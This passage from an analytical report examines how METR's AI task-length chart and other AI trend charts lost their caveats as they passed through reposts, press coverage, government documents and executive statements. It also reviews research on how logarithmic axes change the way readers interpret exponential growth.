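Naam published an essay the next day with an edited version of METR's chart, under a title calling the chart wrong. By then, both critics and enthusiasts were spreading the chart. A later section covers Naam's argument against it, which uses data from inside OpenAI and Google.

### What a repost leaves out

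METR had already left out some of the detail before anyone outside the organization shared the chart. The abstract of its 2025 paper calls the measure the "50%-task-completion time horizon", a name that includes the success level. The summary at the top of METR's blog post, which Witkin quotes, instead uses the phrase "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". It omits the 50% and uses the word "software" only in its last sentence. Marcus and Davis also complained that the widely shared graph, which had everyday labels such as "find fact on web" along its axis, was not in the technical paper.

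The press sometimes made the success level sound higher than it was. Roose wrote that the length of task an AI agent could complete "reliably" was doubling every seven months. METR's threshold was a 50% success rate, which is not reliable in any ordinary sense, and a reader of that article could not have known it was so low.

A single retelling can keep some details and lose others. When METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart in late 2025, the website Aigazine described the result for a general audience. The table compares Aigazine's description with the original estimates, which METR later republished with their intervals.

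| Element | METR's original | Aigazine's description |
|---|---|---|
| What the hours measure | How long the tasks take people | "how long different models can work" |
| Success level | 50% | 50% |
| Type of task | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity | Software engineering |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4.8 hours, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20 | More than 4 hours |
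| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (interval 1.1 to 4.7) | About 2 to 3 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.9 hours (interval 1.4 to 6.9) | About 2 to 3 hours |
| The lead of Claude Opus 4.5 | The three intervals overlap | "clearly setting the pace" |
| Human times behind the top of the chart | People had completed 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions | "calibrated against human performance" |

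Aigazine kept the success level and the type of task, the details that critics most often accuse reposts of dropping. The error in the first row is its most serious because it changes the meaning of every number on the axis. Its claim about Claude Opus 4.5's lead is more defensible than the overlapping intervals suggest, since an unlucky choice of tasks tends to move all the dots in the same direction. The model was probably ahead, but the size of its lead was much less certain than "clearly" implies.

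Leaving out the confidence interval mattered more once the tasks were nearly too easy for the best models. On Odd Lots, a host read out the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 11 hours and 59 minutes, against 5 hours and 50 minutes for the previous record holder, GPT-5.3-Codex, and said the increase had blown people's minds. Cotra had reported in March that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours, below the old record, so a figure given to the minute sounded more precise than it was.

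Copies also keep numbers that METR has since changed on its own page, because METR can't correct screenshots or videos that people are already sharing. The Natural 20 newsletter used a horizon of 14.5 hours, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR soon lowered that estimate to 12 hours, the figure that Cotra and Odd Lots used.

People who repost the chart also choose between two versions, one for 50% success and one for 80%. Mowshowitz observed that they usually pick the 50% version, which has much longer horizons. The 80% version would remind readers how quickly the horizons shrink when the required reliability rises, although METR (2026) called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" in a January note on the chart's limits.

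Even a repost that keeps every element of the chart can make readers too confident. Some versions have a shaded band around the trendline, and Witkin heard from people who thought it covered all the uncertainty in the measurements. But the band, like the error bars on the dots, leaves out uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.

The Odd Lots host had a full version of the chart and read out its 50% success level, but admitted to first thinking that Claude Opus 4.6 could work on its own for 12 hours. The axis is in hours and the dots are AI models, so "hours of AI work" is the natural guess. Todd's explainer avoided this misreading by telling readers that METR sorted the tasks by how long they take humans, then looked for the longest ones where each model still completed more than half.

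No one knows how often reposts on X drop each element. Marcus and Davis wrote that "literally none" of the tweets they saw mentioned that a graph of software tasks might not apply to other kinds of thinking. Witkin wrote that the posts' usual message was that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. These are the impressions of critics who were looking for bad examples, and neither essay includes a count.

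### What studies of pandemic charts found

Charts of cases and deaths spread widely on social media during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Viral Visualizations*, published in 2021, Crystal Lee and colleagues at MIT analyzed roughly half a million tweets to see which communities shared which kinds of chart. They also spent about six months observing Facebook groups whose members opposed mask rules and lockdowns.

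The researchers found that members of the groups knew how to read charts. Members downloaded official data, argued over which measure to plot, taught one another to make graphs and warned one another about biased sources. Their charts often looked much like those of health agencies and used the same numbers. The groups and the agencies reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about which data mattered and which institutions to trust.

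*Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (2023), by Maxim Lisnic and colleagues at the University of Utah, examined nearly 10,000 tweets with pandemic charts. The researchers noted which charts broke a common design rule, for example by starting the vertical axis above zero, which exaggerates small differences. They separately noted which posts contained an error of reasoning. Many misleading posts used a sound chart, often one made by a health agency or a newspaper. Design faults, the usual subject of advice on misleading charts, were not the main way that people misled with charts, and charts with these faults were not especially likely to accompany bad reasoning.

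In those posts, the error was in the poster's argument about the chart. Some people picked a period or country that suited their case. Others assumed that one event caused whatever followed it, treated an arbitrary threshold as decisive, or ignored known problems with how the data had been collected.

People can make several of the same errors with METR's chart. Without altering the image, a poster can quote the doubling time from whichever period is fastest, treat a horizon of one work week as the point at which AI replaces an employee, or overlook that the times for most of the longest tasks are estimates. If the Utah result also holds for AI charts, checking them for truncated axes and missing labels would catch only a minority of the misleading posts.

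People have used METR's work much as they used the MIT study. In a randomized trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Roose wrote that sceptics seized on that trial much as optimists had seized on METR's time horizon. In an early 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that the tools were by then probably speeding programmers up by about 20%.

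Neither study covered AI, and their findings may not fully apply to it. Pandemic charts related to rules people were living under at the time, and opinion about those rules split along political lines. Charts of AI progress are mostly used to argue about the future, and their audience may not be divided in the same way. Pandemic charts also showed cases and deaths, which readers already understood, while METR's measure needs explaining. People may therefore misread the measure itself more often in AI charts than they did in Covid charts.

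Both teams also studied the people who post charts. They could see what arguments these people attached to the charts, but they did not ask viewers what they believed before and after seeing a chart.

### What audience figures measure

View counts don't measure belief either. X records a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not the person reads it, and can count the same person more than once. The tens of millions of views for Shumer's essay don't show how many people reached the passage about METR, how many already agreed, or how many came away thinking it was all hype.

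Even figures like these are missing for most of the chart's spread. Accounts of it often use phrases such as "took off" and "reposted to death", but these come from people who follow AI closely and whose own feeds are full of it. Likes and votes are easier to find, but they reflect the views of a site's regular readers more than those of the public. Naam's attack on the chart had 115 likes on Substack soon after it appeared, and ErnestScribbler's technical check of METR's trend had a score of 3 on LessWrong.

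In a 2025 letter that Witkin quotes, Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". If he is right, the chart reached some people who had no settled view, and theirs are the beliefs it could most easily have shaped. But this is one insider's impression, not based on a survey.

The Natural 20 newsletter cited falling software shares, which had lost over a trillion dollars in value within weeks, as practical confirmation of METR's trend. But if investors were trading on the chart, as the Odd Lots hosts believed, the fall partly reflected the chart's popularity and isn't independent evidence that the chart is right. Share prices also can't isolate the chart's influence on investors, because news of new products moved those shares too. The same newsletter reported that IBM's stock had dropped 13%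 in a day after Anthropic announced that Claude could modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use.

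## How have governments and company leaders used the charts?

Governments have used trend charts in their own documents, mostly with more care than people on social media. The fullest example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, with technical advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations.

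Their section on what AI may be able to do by 2030 includes Epoch AI's chart of training compute and METR's task-length chart, and extends both trends. They wrote that if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers could train models in 2030 with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today (five years of fivefold growth is an increase of 3,125 times).

For task length, they chose METR's chart for an 80% success rate, although most people repost the one for 50%. The 80% chart showed AI completing tasks of about 30 minutes, while the 50% chart would have shown more than two hours. If the length kept doubling every seven months, AI could complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

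The trend line goes higher than that. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. Doubling that every seven months gives about 78 hours, or two working weeks, at the start of 2030 and more than six working weeks by the end of that year. The lower figure may be deliberately cautious, or it may be based on 24-hour days.

Bengio and colleagues kept most of METR's caveats, including that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions and that the tasks lack features of real work such as incomplete information. But in the list of key developments at the front, which busy readers are most likely to see, they wrote that AI agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour programming tasks. They didn't give the success rate there, and a system that fails one time in five isn't reliable.

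One number in the technical supplement also looks doubtful. According to the supplement, models that succeed half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks. METR's formula, with an 80% horizon of about half an hour, gives roughly 40% for four-hour tasks. The raw results for tasks of that length may have been worse than the fitted curve, but the supplement's figure implies a much sharper drop than the curve shows.

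Bengio and colleagues also included four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Progress could stall, like the speed of passenger aircraft after 1960, or slow down, like the discovery of antibiotics. It could continue, like Moore's law, or accelerate, like DNA sequencing. In the third scenario, AI can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month, which is about where METR's trend line leads. Bengio and colleagues called all four scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities, so they presented the straight line as one possibility among several.

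### American economists

Two American government bodies have used the same kind of evidence in papers about the economy. In January 2026 the White House released the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, whose introduction describes many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption as "doubling every few months". The economists concluded that future AI would probably be very different from today's. Readers can't tell from the passage which measures they meant, and a doubling in spending means something very different from a doubling in test scores or users.

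The economists were more careful about AGI. They accepted that a machine able to do every human task would cause explosive growth, but excluded that case from their analysis. Their table of other people's estimates shows GDP gains ranging from about 1% to more than 45%. The trend supports the claim that AI is changing fast, and the economists used it to argue for keeping America's lead, but they didn't use it to predict when AGI would arrive.

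METR's 50% chart is the first figure in the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (July 2026), a collection of public data. The figure's labels avoid the most common misreadings by specifying software engineering tasks, human working time and a 50% chance of success, and a note states that the 95% confidence intervals are left out.

That omission matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, the most conspicuous dot on the chart. It is plotted at 11.98 hours, while the two later models in the data are at 6.4 and 5.7 hours, but the lower end of the interval Cotra reported for it is below both of those values. Readers of the Federal Reserve's version know that intervals exist but can't tell that this one is so wide.

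The other figures in the collection show how many businesses report using AI. Between late December 2025 and mid-June 2026, the share rose from about 30% to 38% among firms with 250 or more employees, and from 17% to 20% among firms with one to four employees. Readers who see these numbers next to the task-length chart are less likely to assume that the economy changes as fast as the models do.

### How a British estimate lost its qualifications

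The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, produces its own task-length chart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, applied METR's method to cybersecurity tasks. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The report gives a doubling time of roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so the real pace could be faster. The task lengths were estimated by experts rather than measured by timing people doing the tasks.

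AISI told readers not to treat the report as a forecast, but its staff wrote in the introduction that in the coming years the trend could plausibly lead to what people widely accept as AGI.

The estimate then passed through several official texts.

| Text | What is doubling | Doubling time | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI report, main text | Length of cyber tasks at 50% success | About 8 months | An upper bound |
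| AISI report, first finding in the summary | "Performance in some areas" | 8 months | "Some areas" |
| Government press release | Duration of some cyber tasks that AI completes without human direction | About 8 months | "Some", "roughly" |
| AISI estimate of February 2026 | Length of cyber tasks at 80% success | 4.7 months | Since late 2024, with a limit on the text a model may use |
| Ministers' letter to business leaders | "Frontier model capabilities" | 4 months | None |

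The UK government press release described the measure more precisely than the opening of AISI's own summary did. The wording changed more in April 2026, when ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI and cyberattacks. They attributed to AISI the finding that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months before. The letter's previous sentence mentions cyber capabilities, so a careful reader might guess that the figure refers to those, but the sentence reads as a claim about AI in general when quoted alone.

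The doubling time had also changed, from 4.7 months to four, which raises the implied growth over a year from almost sixfold to eightfold. AISI may have given ministers a newer estimate, because Claude Mythos Preview had just done much better than the trend predicted. That would explain the shorter doubling time but not the wider subject. In a later post, AISI called its fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and its staff didn't yet know whether the newest models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

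### A forecast from Brussels with no chart

The best-known official statement about AI timelines came from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, on May 20, 2025. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (von der Leyen, 2025), she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

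The text of the speech cites no chart, study or survey. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out where the claim came from. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied statements by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

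On November 10, 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. They wanted the Commission to seek impartial evidence and argued that the executives' claims were "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". Shrishak and Birhane (2025) report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that more than 200 people had signed the request a week later.

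A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech. The critics' version also changed what von der Leyen had said. MLex, a regulatory news service, wrote in its summary that she claimed AI would "reach human-level reasoning", but her words were "approach human reasoning". "Approach" is so vague that no event in 2026 could clearly prove her right or wrong.

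The scientists were right about the evidence. Three chief executives who all profit from investment in AI are a poor sample of expert opinion, even if their expectations are sincere and well informed. The Commission could have cited surveys of researchers or forecasters, which gave a wide range of dates.

A trend line may still have influenced the speech indirectly. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that extrapolating the curves so far suggested AI would reach human level by 2026 or 2027, though he listed things that could delay it. If the Commission drew on that view, the date in the speech did come from a chart, but von der Leyen received it without the data or Amodei's caveats.

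She used similar language that October. LaPresse (2025) reported that she listed "the exponential growth of artificial intelligence" among Europe's challenges in a speech to the European Parliament. She didn't say what was growing exponentially. It could have been compute, task length, investment or use, each of which has its own doubling time.

### What company leaders show and say

Some memorable pictures of AI growth come from product events. At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared the supercomputers that Microsoft had built for OpenAI to sea animals. The one that trained GPT-3 was a shark, the one that trained GPT-4 was an orca, and the newest was a whale. Scott gave no measurements. The animals stood for the size of the computers, so the audience had to guess how much better a model trained on the newest one would be.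 People who saw the picture of GPT-3 and GPT-4 as two circles had been left to make the same guess.

At the Computex trade show in June 2024, Nvidia's Jensen Huang showed a slide in which the computing power of the company's AI chips rose about a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 to 20,000 trillion operations a second. But the first figure was for calculations with 16-bit numbers and the last was for 4-bit numbers, which are less precise. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles how many calculations a chip can do, so the change of format accounts for about a factor of four. Without that change, the growth would be about 260-fold, and the doubling time would be 12 months instead of less than ten. The slide labeled the formats, but its single rising curve makes the points look like measurements of the same thing.

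Sam Altman put trends into words in a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*. One of them was that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. That is at the fast end of the range of five- to tenfold that *The Price of Progress* later found. Another was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. As a formula:

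intelligence ≈ a × log(resources)

where a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount of intelligence, so exponentially growing spending buys only steady gains. Altman reached a more dramatic conclusion with the remaining observation, that the economic and social value of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. This is the step that justifies the spending, and the essay offers no measurement of it.

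By 2026 the statements had become bolder. In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that if the exponential continued, AI would surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years. He added that this wasn't certain, though the trend had a track record of about a decade. On a podcast in July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity".

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney objected to Altman's remark in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They pointed out that the mathematician Vernor Vinge had used "singularity" for machines that exceed human intelligence and improve themselves ever faster. Current models can't change while running, and making a smarter one takes another training run. That rules out a single model rewriting itself, though it is a weaker argument against the view that AI will speed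 up the research behind the next training run. A trend chart could help test whether that is happening, but Altman's remark, as quoted, doesn't specify a quantity to plot.

### Who draws the line forward, and who gains

The official documents mostly describe what they measure and mention at least some of the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues extended the trend, but made the result conditional and included other scenarios. AISI fitted a curve and declined to call it a forecast. Company leaders more often gave a conclusion with a date or a slogan, which their audience had less chance to check. Amodei's January essay is a partial exception, because it states the condition its forecast depends on.

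Whether people kept the charts' qualifications depended partly on the format. Bengio and colleagues had outside reviewers and room for a technical supplement, while Huang had a few minutes per slide. In speeches and letters, politicians dropped qualifications much as executives did.

Companies gain from the belief that the lines will keep rising. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft rents out the computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for training runs before the revenue arrives. That is a reason to check their charts carefully, but it doesn't make the charts wrong. People at these companies also sometimes argue for measures that could cost them money. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026).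 Someone who only wanted to sell AI would have little reason to sign, though the request would also fit a company that wanted its products to look powerful or feared being the only one to slow down.

Officials have their own interests. The Council of Economic Advisers was arguing for the president's AI policy, and von der Leyen wanted a more flexible budget. METR and AISI don't sell AI models, but fast progress makes their work seem more important. These interests don't determine whether a particular trend line is accurate.

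### Should briefings include them?

The main argument for using the charts in briefings is that governments plan over long periods. An EU budget lasts seven years. If task length doubled every seven months over that period, it would double 12 times and end up about 4,000 times as long. Officials who know only what AI can do today would have no warning of such a change, but seeing the trend lets them at least ask what would happen if it continued. A trend also offers some evidence before harm occurs, which could help with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early or act too late if they wait for proof.

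Charts also save time, since AISI has tested more than 30 models over two years and few ministers will read each result. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues to policymakers that METR's chart has the same exponential shape at an 80% success rate as at 50%, so the basic message doesn't depend on accepting a low success rate.

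The charts' brevity is also a reason for caution about using them in briefings. A minister who remembers one number from a briefing will probably remember the doubling time, and the British letter shows how quickly people can lose track of what such a number measures. An official logo then gives the simplified claim more authority than it would have in a post on X. A chart of software or cyber tasks is also little help in predicting when AI will affect hospitals, courts or farms, which may matter more to the person being briefed.

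Official charts also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues covered evidence published before December 2025 and gave METR's doubling time as seven months. In January, days before their report came out, METR published a revision that showed a faster pace for recent models, though it warned that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The newest model in the Federal Reserve's July collection was from March. A government that relies on an old chart may underestimate the recent pace, although critics usually complain that the charts exaggerate progress.

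A briefing can avoid many of these problems by naming the tasks and the success rate in the same sentence as the doubling time, giving the date of the data, and showing what follows if growth slows or speeds up. Bengio and colleagues did almost all of this, but their document was far longer than most policymakers would read.

### Whether a chart changed a decision

All these documents show that officials had access to the charts, but decisions that the charts changed are much harder to find.

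The sources for von der Leyen's speech are unusually well documented, but even so, their influence on policy is doubtful. She wanted a more flexible EU budget because 90% of it was allocated from the start. She gave AI two sentences as one example, alongside natural disasters and the emergencies of the previous five years, and her argument would have held without it.

Shrishak and Birhane see a wider effect. They cite the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI, and the EU's aim of tripling its data center capacity in five to seven years. The Commission published that plan in April 2025, a month before the speech, so the speech can't have caused it. Executives' claims may have influenced both. But the EU also had other reasons to build data centers, including its wish to depend less on American technology, and we can't tell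 from the similar wording which reason was decisive.

The British case comes closest to showing that a trend estimate led to action. AISI estimated a trend, ministers used it in their letter, and Natalie Black of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, then wrote to operators of essential services. She linked to the ministers' letter, told operators to follow official advice on AI and cybersecurity, and promised to discuss where further action might be needed. But she also linked to AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, and the ministers had written a week after Anthropic announced that model. Concern about that model alone could have prompted both letters, even if AISI had never estimated a trend.

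Public documents may also miss influence that happened in private. Before its first trends report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Officials could have changed their plans after a confidential briefing without citing it. Drafts of a policy from before and after such a briefing, or minutes in which officials gave the trend as their reason, would be much better evidence than a chart in a finished report. The Irish request to the Commission uncovered the sources of two sentences in a speech. Similar requests about spending or regulation could show whether officials had the trend line before they made a decision or added it later to support one.

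## How do a logarithmic axis and a drawn trendline change what readers see?

The best evidence on how people read such charts comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020, newspapers and health agencies published the same curves of cases and deaths on linear and logarithmic axes, and several research teams tested how the choice of axis affected readers. None of them tested a chart of AI progress. The effects may differ in size for AI, because the participants were living through the pandemic and many had already seen similar charts. But the curves have the same shape, because early epidemics also grow exponentially.

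### Reading amounts

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US adults a chart of American Covid-19 deaths up to April 18, 2020. About half saw a linear axis and the rest a log axis. The researchers then asked whether deaths had increased more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12. The team's summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that 84% of the people with the linear chart correctly chose the later period, compared with 41% of those with the log chart.

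People did worse with the log chart than if they had guessed between the two periods, which would have made about half of them right, so the chart misled them. Deaths were growing by a smaller percentage each week, so the earlier rise is taller on a log axis even though the later one added more deaths.

The gap was wider for an invented disease, where people couldn't rely on what they knew from the news. The regression results imply that about 92% of people who saw the linear chart answered a similar question correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw the log chart. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

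People make the same mistake with single values. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 students in Vilnius, Lithuania, a linear or log chart of invented case numbers for three countries and asked how many new cases Spain had on day 6. The answer was 300, which on the log chart is about halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. Of the students with the linear chart, 86% chose the right answer from four options, compared with 42% of those with the log chart. Many of the others with the log chart chose 500, as if the axis were linear. Training in mathematics did not prevent this mistake. Among students with the log chart, 62% of the computer science students made it, compared with 31% of the language students, though with groups this small the difference could be chance.

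Scientists also have trouble reading logarithmic axes. In a 2018 survey by Menge and colleagues, 93% of professional ecologists interpreted graphs with linear axes correctly, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

The pandemic questions so far all ask about amounts, which suits a linear chart. A commenter on Romano and colleagues' summary raised this objection and added that their log chart had no label between 10,000 and 100,000, while the linear one had a label every 10,000. The researchers accepted that people might do better with other questions or a different log chart. But they had taken both charts from a popular website, so the public was seeing the same sparse labels.

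### Judging where a curve is heading

In the Lithuanian study, the Czech outbreak followed the Spanish one with a delay, while the Finnish outbreak stayed small. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked students whether Czech cases were more likely to grow like Spain's or like Finland's. With the log chart, 96% correctly chose Spain, against 60% with the linear chart. The Czech curve was still low on the linear chart, so it looked like the Finnish one, but its slope on the log chart showed that cases were growing like Spain's.

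Students who saw the linear chart also underestimated the number of Czech cases on day 10. The correct number was 640, but on average the language students guessed 282 and the computer science students guessed 414. Students who saw the log chart guessed too high.

The low guesses are an example of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by thinking of it as linear. The bias appears even without a chart. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans in March 2020 to guess total US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so people underestimated the growth over the period by about 46%. Earlier researchers had found the same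 bias in people with more mathematical training and in people paid for correct answers.

A log axis might reduce the bias, because it lets people extend a straight line instead of a curve. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. They explained log scales to 122 volunteers, then showed them the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked them to guess the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers did this for five epidemics, with average growth of 31% to 38% a day, on linear and log axes that ended at either 1,000 or 10,000.

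For the slowest epidemic, people who saw the log chart guessed close to the true number, while people who saw the linear chart guessed too low. The log chart's advantage shrank as growth got faster. At 36% a day and above, guesses from the log charts were clearly better than those from only one linear chart, the one with the taller axis, which squeezes early growth along the bottom.

Hutzler and colleagues note that people tend to curve their forecasts upward, but with too small an exponent. If people use only a fraction b of the right exponent, they in effect replace the true doubling time D with a longer one, D/b, and expect reaching any given level to take 1/b times as long as it would on the true trend. With b at 0.7, someone would expect a trend to take ten years to reach a level it will actually reach in seven. Exponential growth bias should therefore lead people to expect AI milestones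 later than the trend implies, and a chart that reduces the bias should lead them to expect those milestones earlier.

Romano and colleagues, however, found that people made less accurate predictions with a log chart than with a linear one. The researchers asked participants to predict the total number of deaths one week ahead. The actual number was 54,256, and the average guess was 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the log chart. About 41% of people with the linear chart gave a number within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast, compared with 30% with the log chart. The researchers suggest the higher number at the top of the log axis may have pulled guesses upward.

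The length of the forecast probably explains much of the disagreement. Deaths rose only 1.4-fold in that week, and an exponential curve is nearly straight on a linear axis over so short a period, so a reader could extend it with a ruler and be roughly right. In the fastest of Hutzler's epidemics, cases rose at least tenfold in ten days, and a reader who extended the curve with a ruler on a linear axis would have missed most of the increase. AI forecasts are closer to this second case because they usually look several doublings ahead.

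Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also found larger errors with log charts in two prediction studies, with 266 and 403 participants. But the difference appeared only in an analysis they adopted afterwards, not in the one they had registered in advance. They said they switched because the original plan left in obvious outliers and made poor use of repeated answers from the same person. The log chart produced more overestimates than the linear chart in one study and more underestimates in the other, though most guesses were too low on both axes.

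In another of their experiments, 384 people ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double. People who saw a log chart did no better than people who saw a linear one, even though the log chart should make this easy, because its steepest line has the shortest doubling time.

Separate studies have found large effects, so there is strong evidence that log axes make it harder for people to read amounts. There is less evidence that they help people see a steady rate of growth. It comes mainly from two small studies, and the volunteers in Hutzler's had log scales explained to them first.

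### Whether the axis changes attitudes

People can understand a chart differently without changing what they believe or want. Ryan and Evers asked 265 people to rate the growth and danger of the virus on seven-point scales. The average growth rating was 5.3 with the linear chart and 4.5 with the log chart. The danger ratings differed much less, at 5.85 and 5.67. In another experiment with 891 people, the log chart again lowered both ratings, along with support for strict policies.

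Romano and colleagues report that people with the log chart were less worried about the health crisis and had different policy preferences, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the difference in worry was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the differences in policy preferences were close to zero. The differences became significant only after the researchers adjusted for people's other answers, including whether they had understood the chart. But because of the axis, far fewer people understood the log chart than the linear one. The people who understood the log chart were probably unlike those who understood the linear one, so comparing them can create a difference that the axis didn't cause.

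Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, surveyed 2,500 people in Canada in early April 2020. One group saw Canadian COVID-19 cases on a linear axis, another saw them on a log axis, and a third saw no chart. Support for the instruction to stay at home was essentially the same in all three groups.

In the Canadian survey, Sevi and colleagues also asked when people expected the government to let nearly everyone go back to work, which is the closest this research comes to measuring a timeline belief. Neither chart changed the expected date. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians may already have had firm opinions, or may have seen so many charts that they learned nothing new from another one. On the first question, support also had little room to rise, since 54% of people had chosen the highest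 score.

Both reasons could apply to people who follow AI closely, who have views about timelines and have seen METR's chart many times. They apply less to someone seeing it for the first time.

The choice of scale could also affect readers' forecasts and their worry in opposite ways. A linear chart makes recent growth look dramatic, but readers who extend it tend to predict numbers that are too low. A log chart looks calmer and can lead to higher predictions. In the American data, people shown the log chart predicted more deaths but were, if anything, less worried. A log chart of AI progress might likewise lead readers to expect AGI sooner but feel less urgency about it, though none of these studies tested this.

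### One set of AI results on both axes

The table uses METR's January 2026 estimates for four models. It gives the height of each model's dot on a chart 100 millimeters tall, first with a linear axis from 0 to 400 minutes and then with a log axis from 1 to 1,000 minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Height on the linear axis | Height on the log axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1 mm | 18 mm |
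| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 30 mm | 69 mm |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 54 mm | 78 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 80 mm | 84 mm |

The horizon gained about 118 minutes between GPT-4 and o3, and 199 between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the linear chart, those gains are 29 and 50 millimeters tall, so readers can easily see that the second is larger. On the log chart, they are 51 and 14 millimeters tall, so the first looks larger. When asked the same kind of question about deaths, most people with the log chart chose the wrong period.

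The dot for Claude Opus 4.5 is also almost exactly halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 minutes on the log axis. A reader who makes the Lithuanian students' mistake would take its horizon to be 550 minutes, or about nine hours, but METR's estimate is five hours and 20 minutes.

The log chart is better for comparing rates. Its dots climb about 2 millimeters a month in both periods, so the percentage growth rate hardly changed. On the linear chart, progress seems to start suddenly in 2025.

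Suppose two readers each draw a straight line from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 and extend it by one year, to November 2026. The reader with the linear chart gets about 11 hours, and the one with the log chart gets about 26. METR's update that month put the frontier at about one work week, or 40 hours, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then. Both readers' estimates were too low, but the one from the linear chart was much further off.

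### A log scale on the horizontal axis

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart of o1's test scores rising steadily as the model used more compute, with the log scale on the horizontal axis instead. In January 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that this reverses what a straight line means. A log scale on the vertical axis, as in a chart like METR's, makes exponential progress look modest, while the one on OpenAI's horizontal axis does the same to an exponential rise in compute.

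A straight line on such a chart is the logarithmic relation that Sam Altman described in *Three Observations*, with a test score in place of intelligence. Turned around, it gives the compute C needed for a score S:

C = 10^((S − a)/b)

where a is the score with one unit of compute and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that b is 20 percentage points. Then raising the score from 20% to 40% takes ten times as much compute, and raising it from 20% to 80% takes 1,000 times as much. Each tenfold increase takes up the same width on the page, so the cost seems to rise evenly. On a linear horizontal axis the same data would climb quickly at first and then become almost flat. Ord also noted that running a model many times and keeping the best answer gives a roughly straight line on this kind of chart. The line is therefore weak evidence that developers have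 found a cleverer method.

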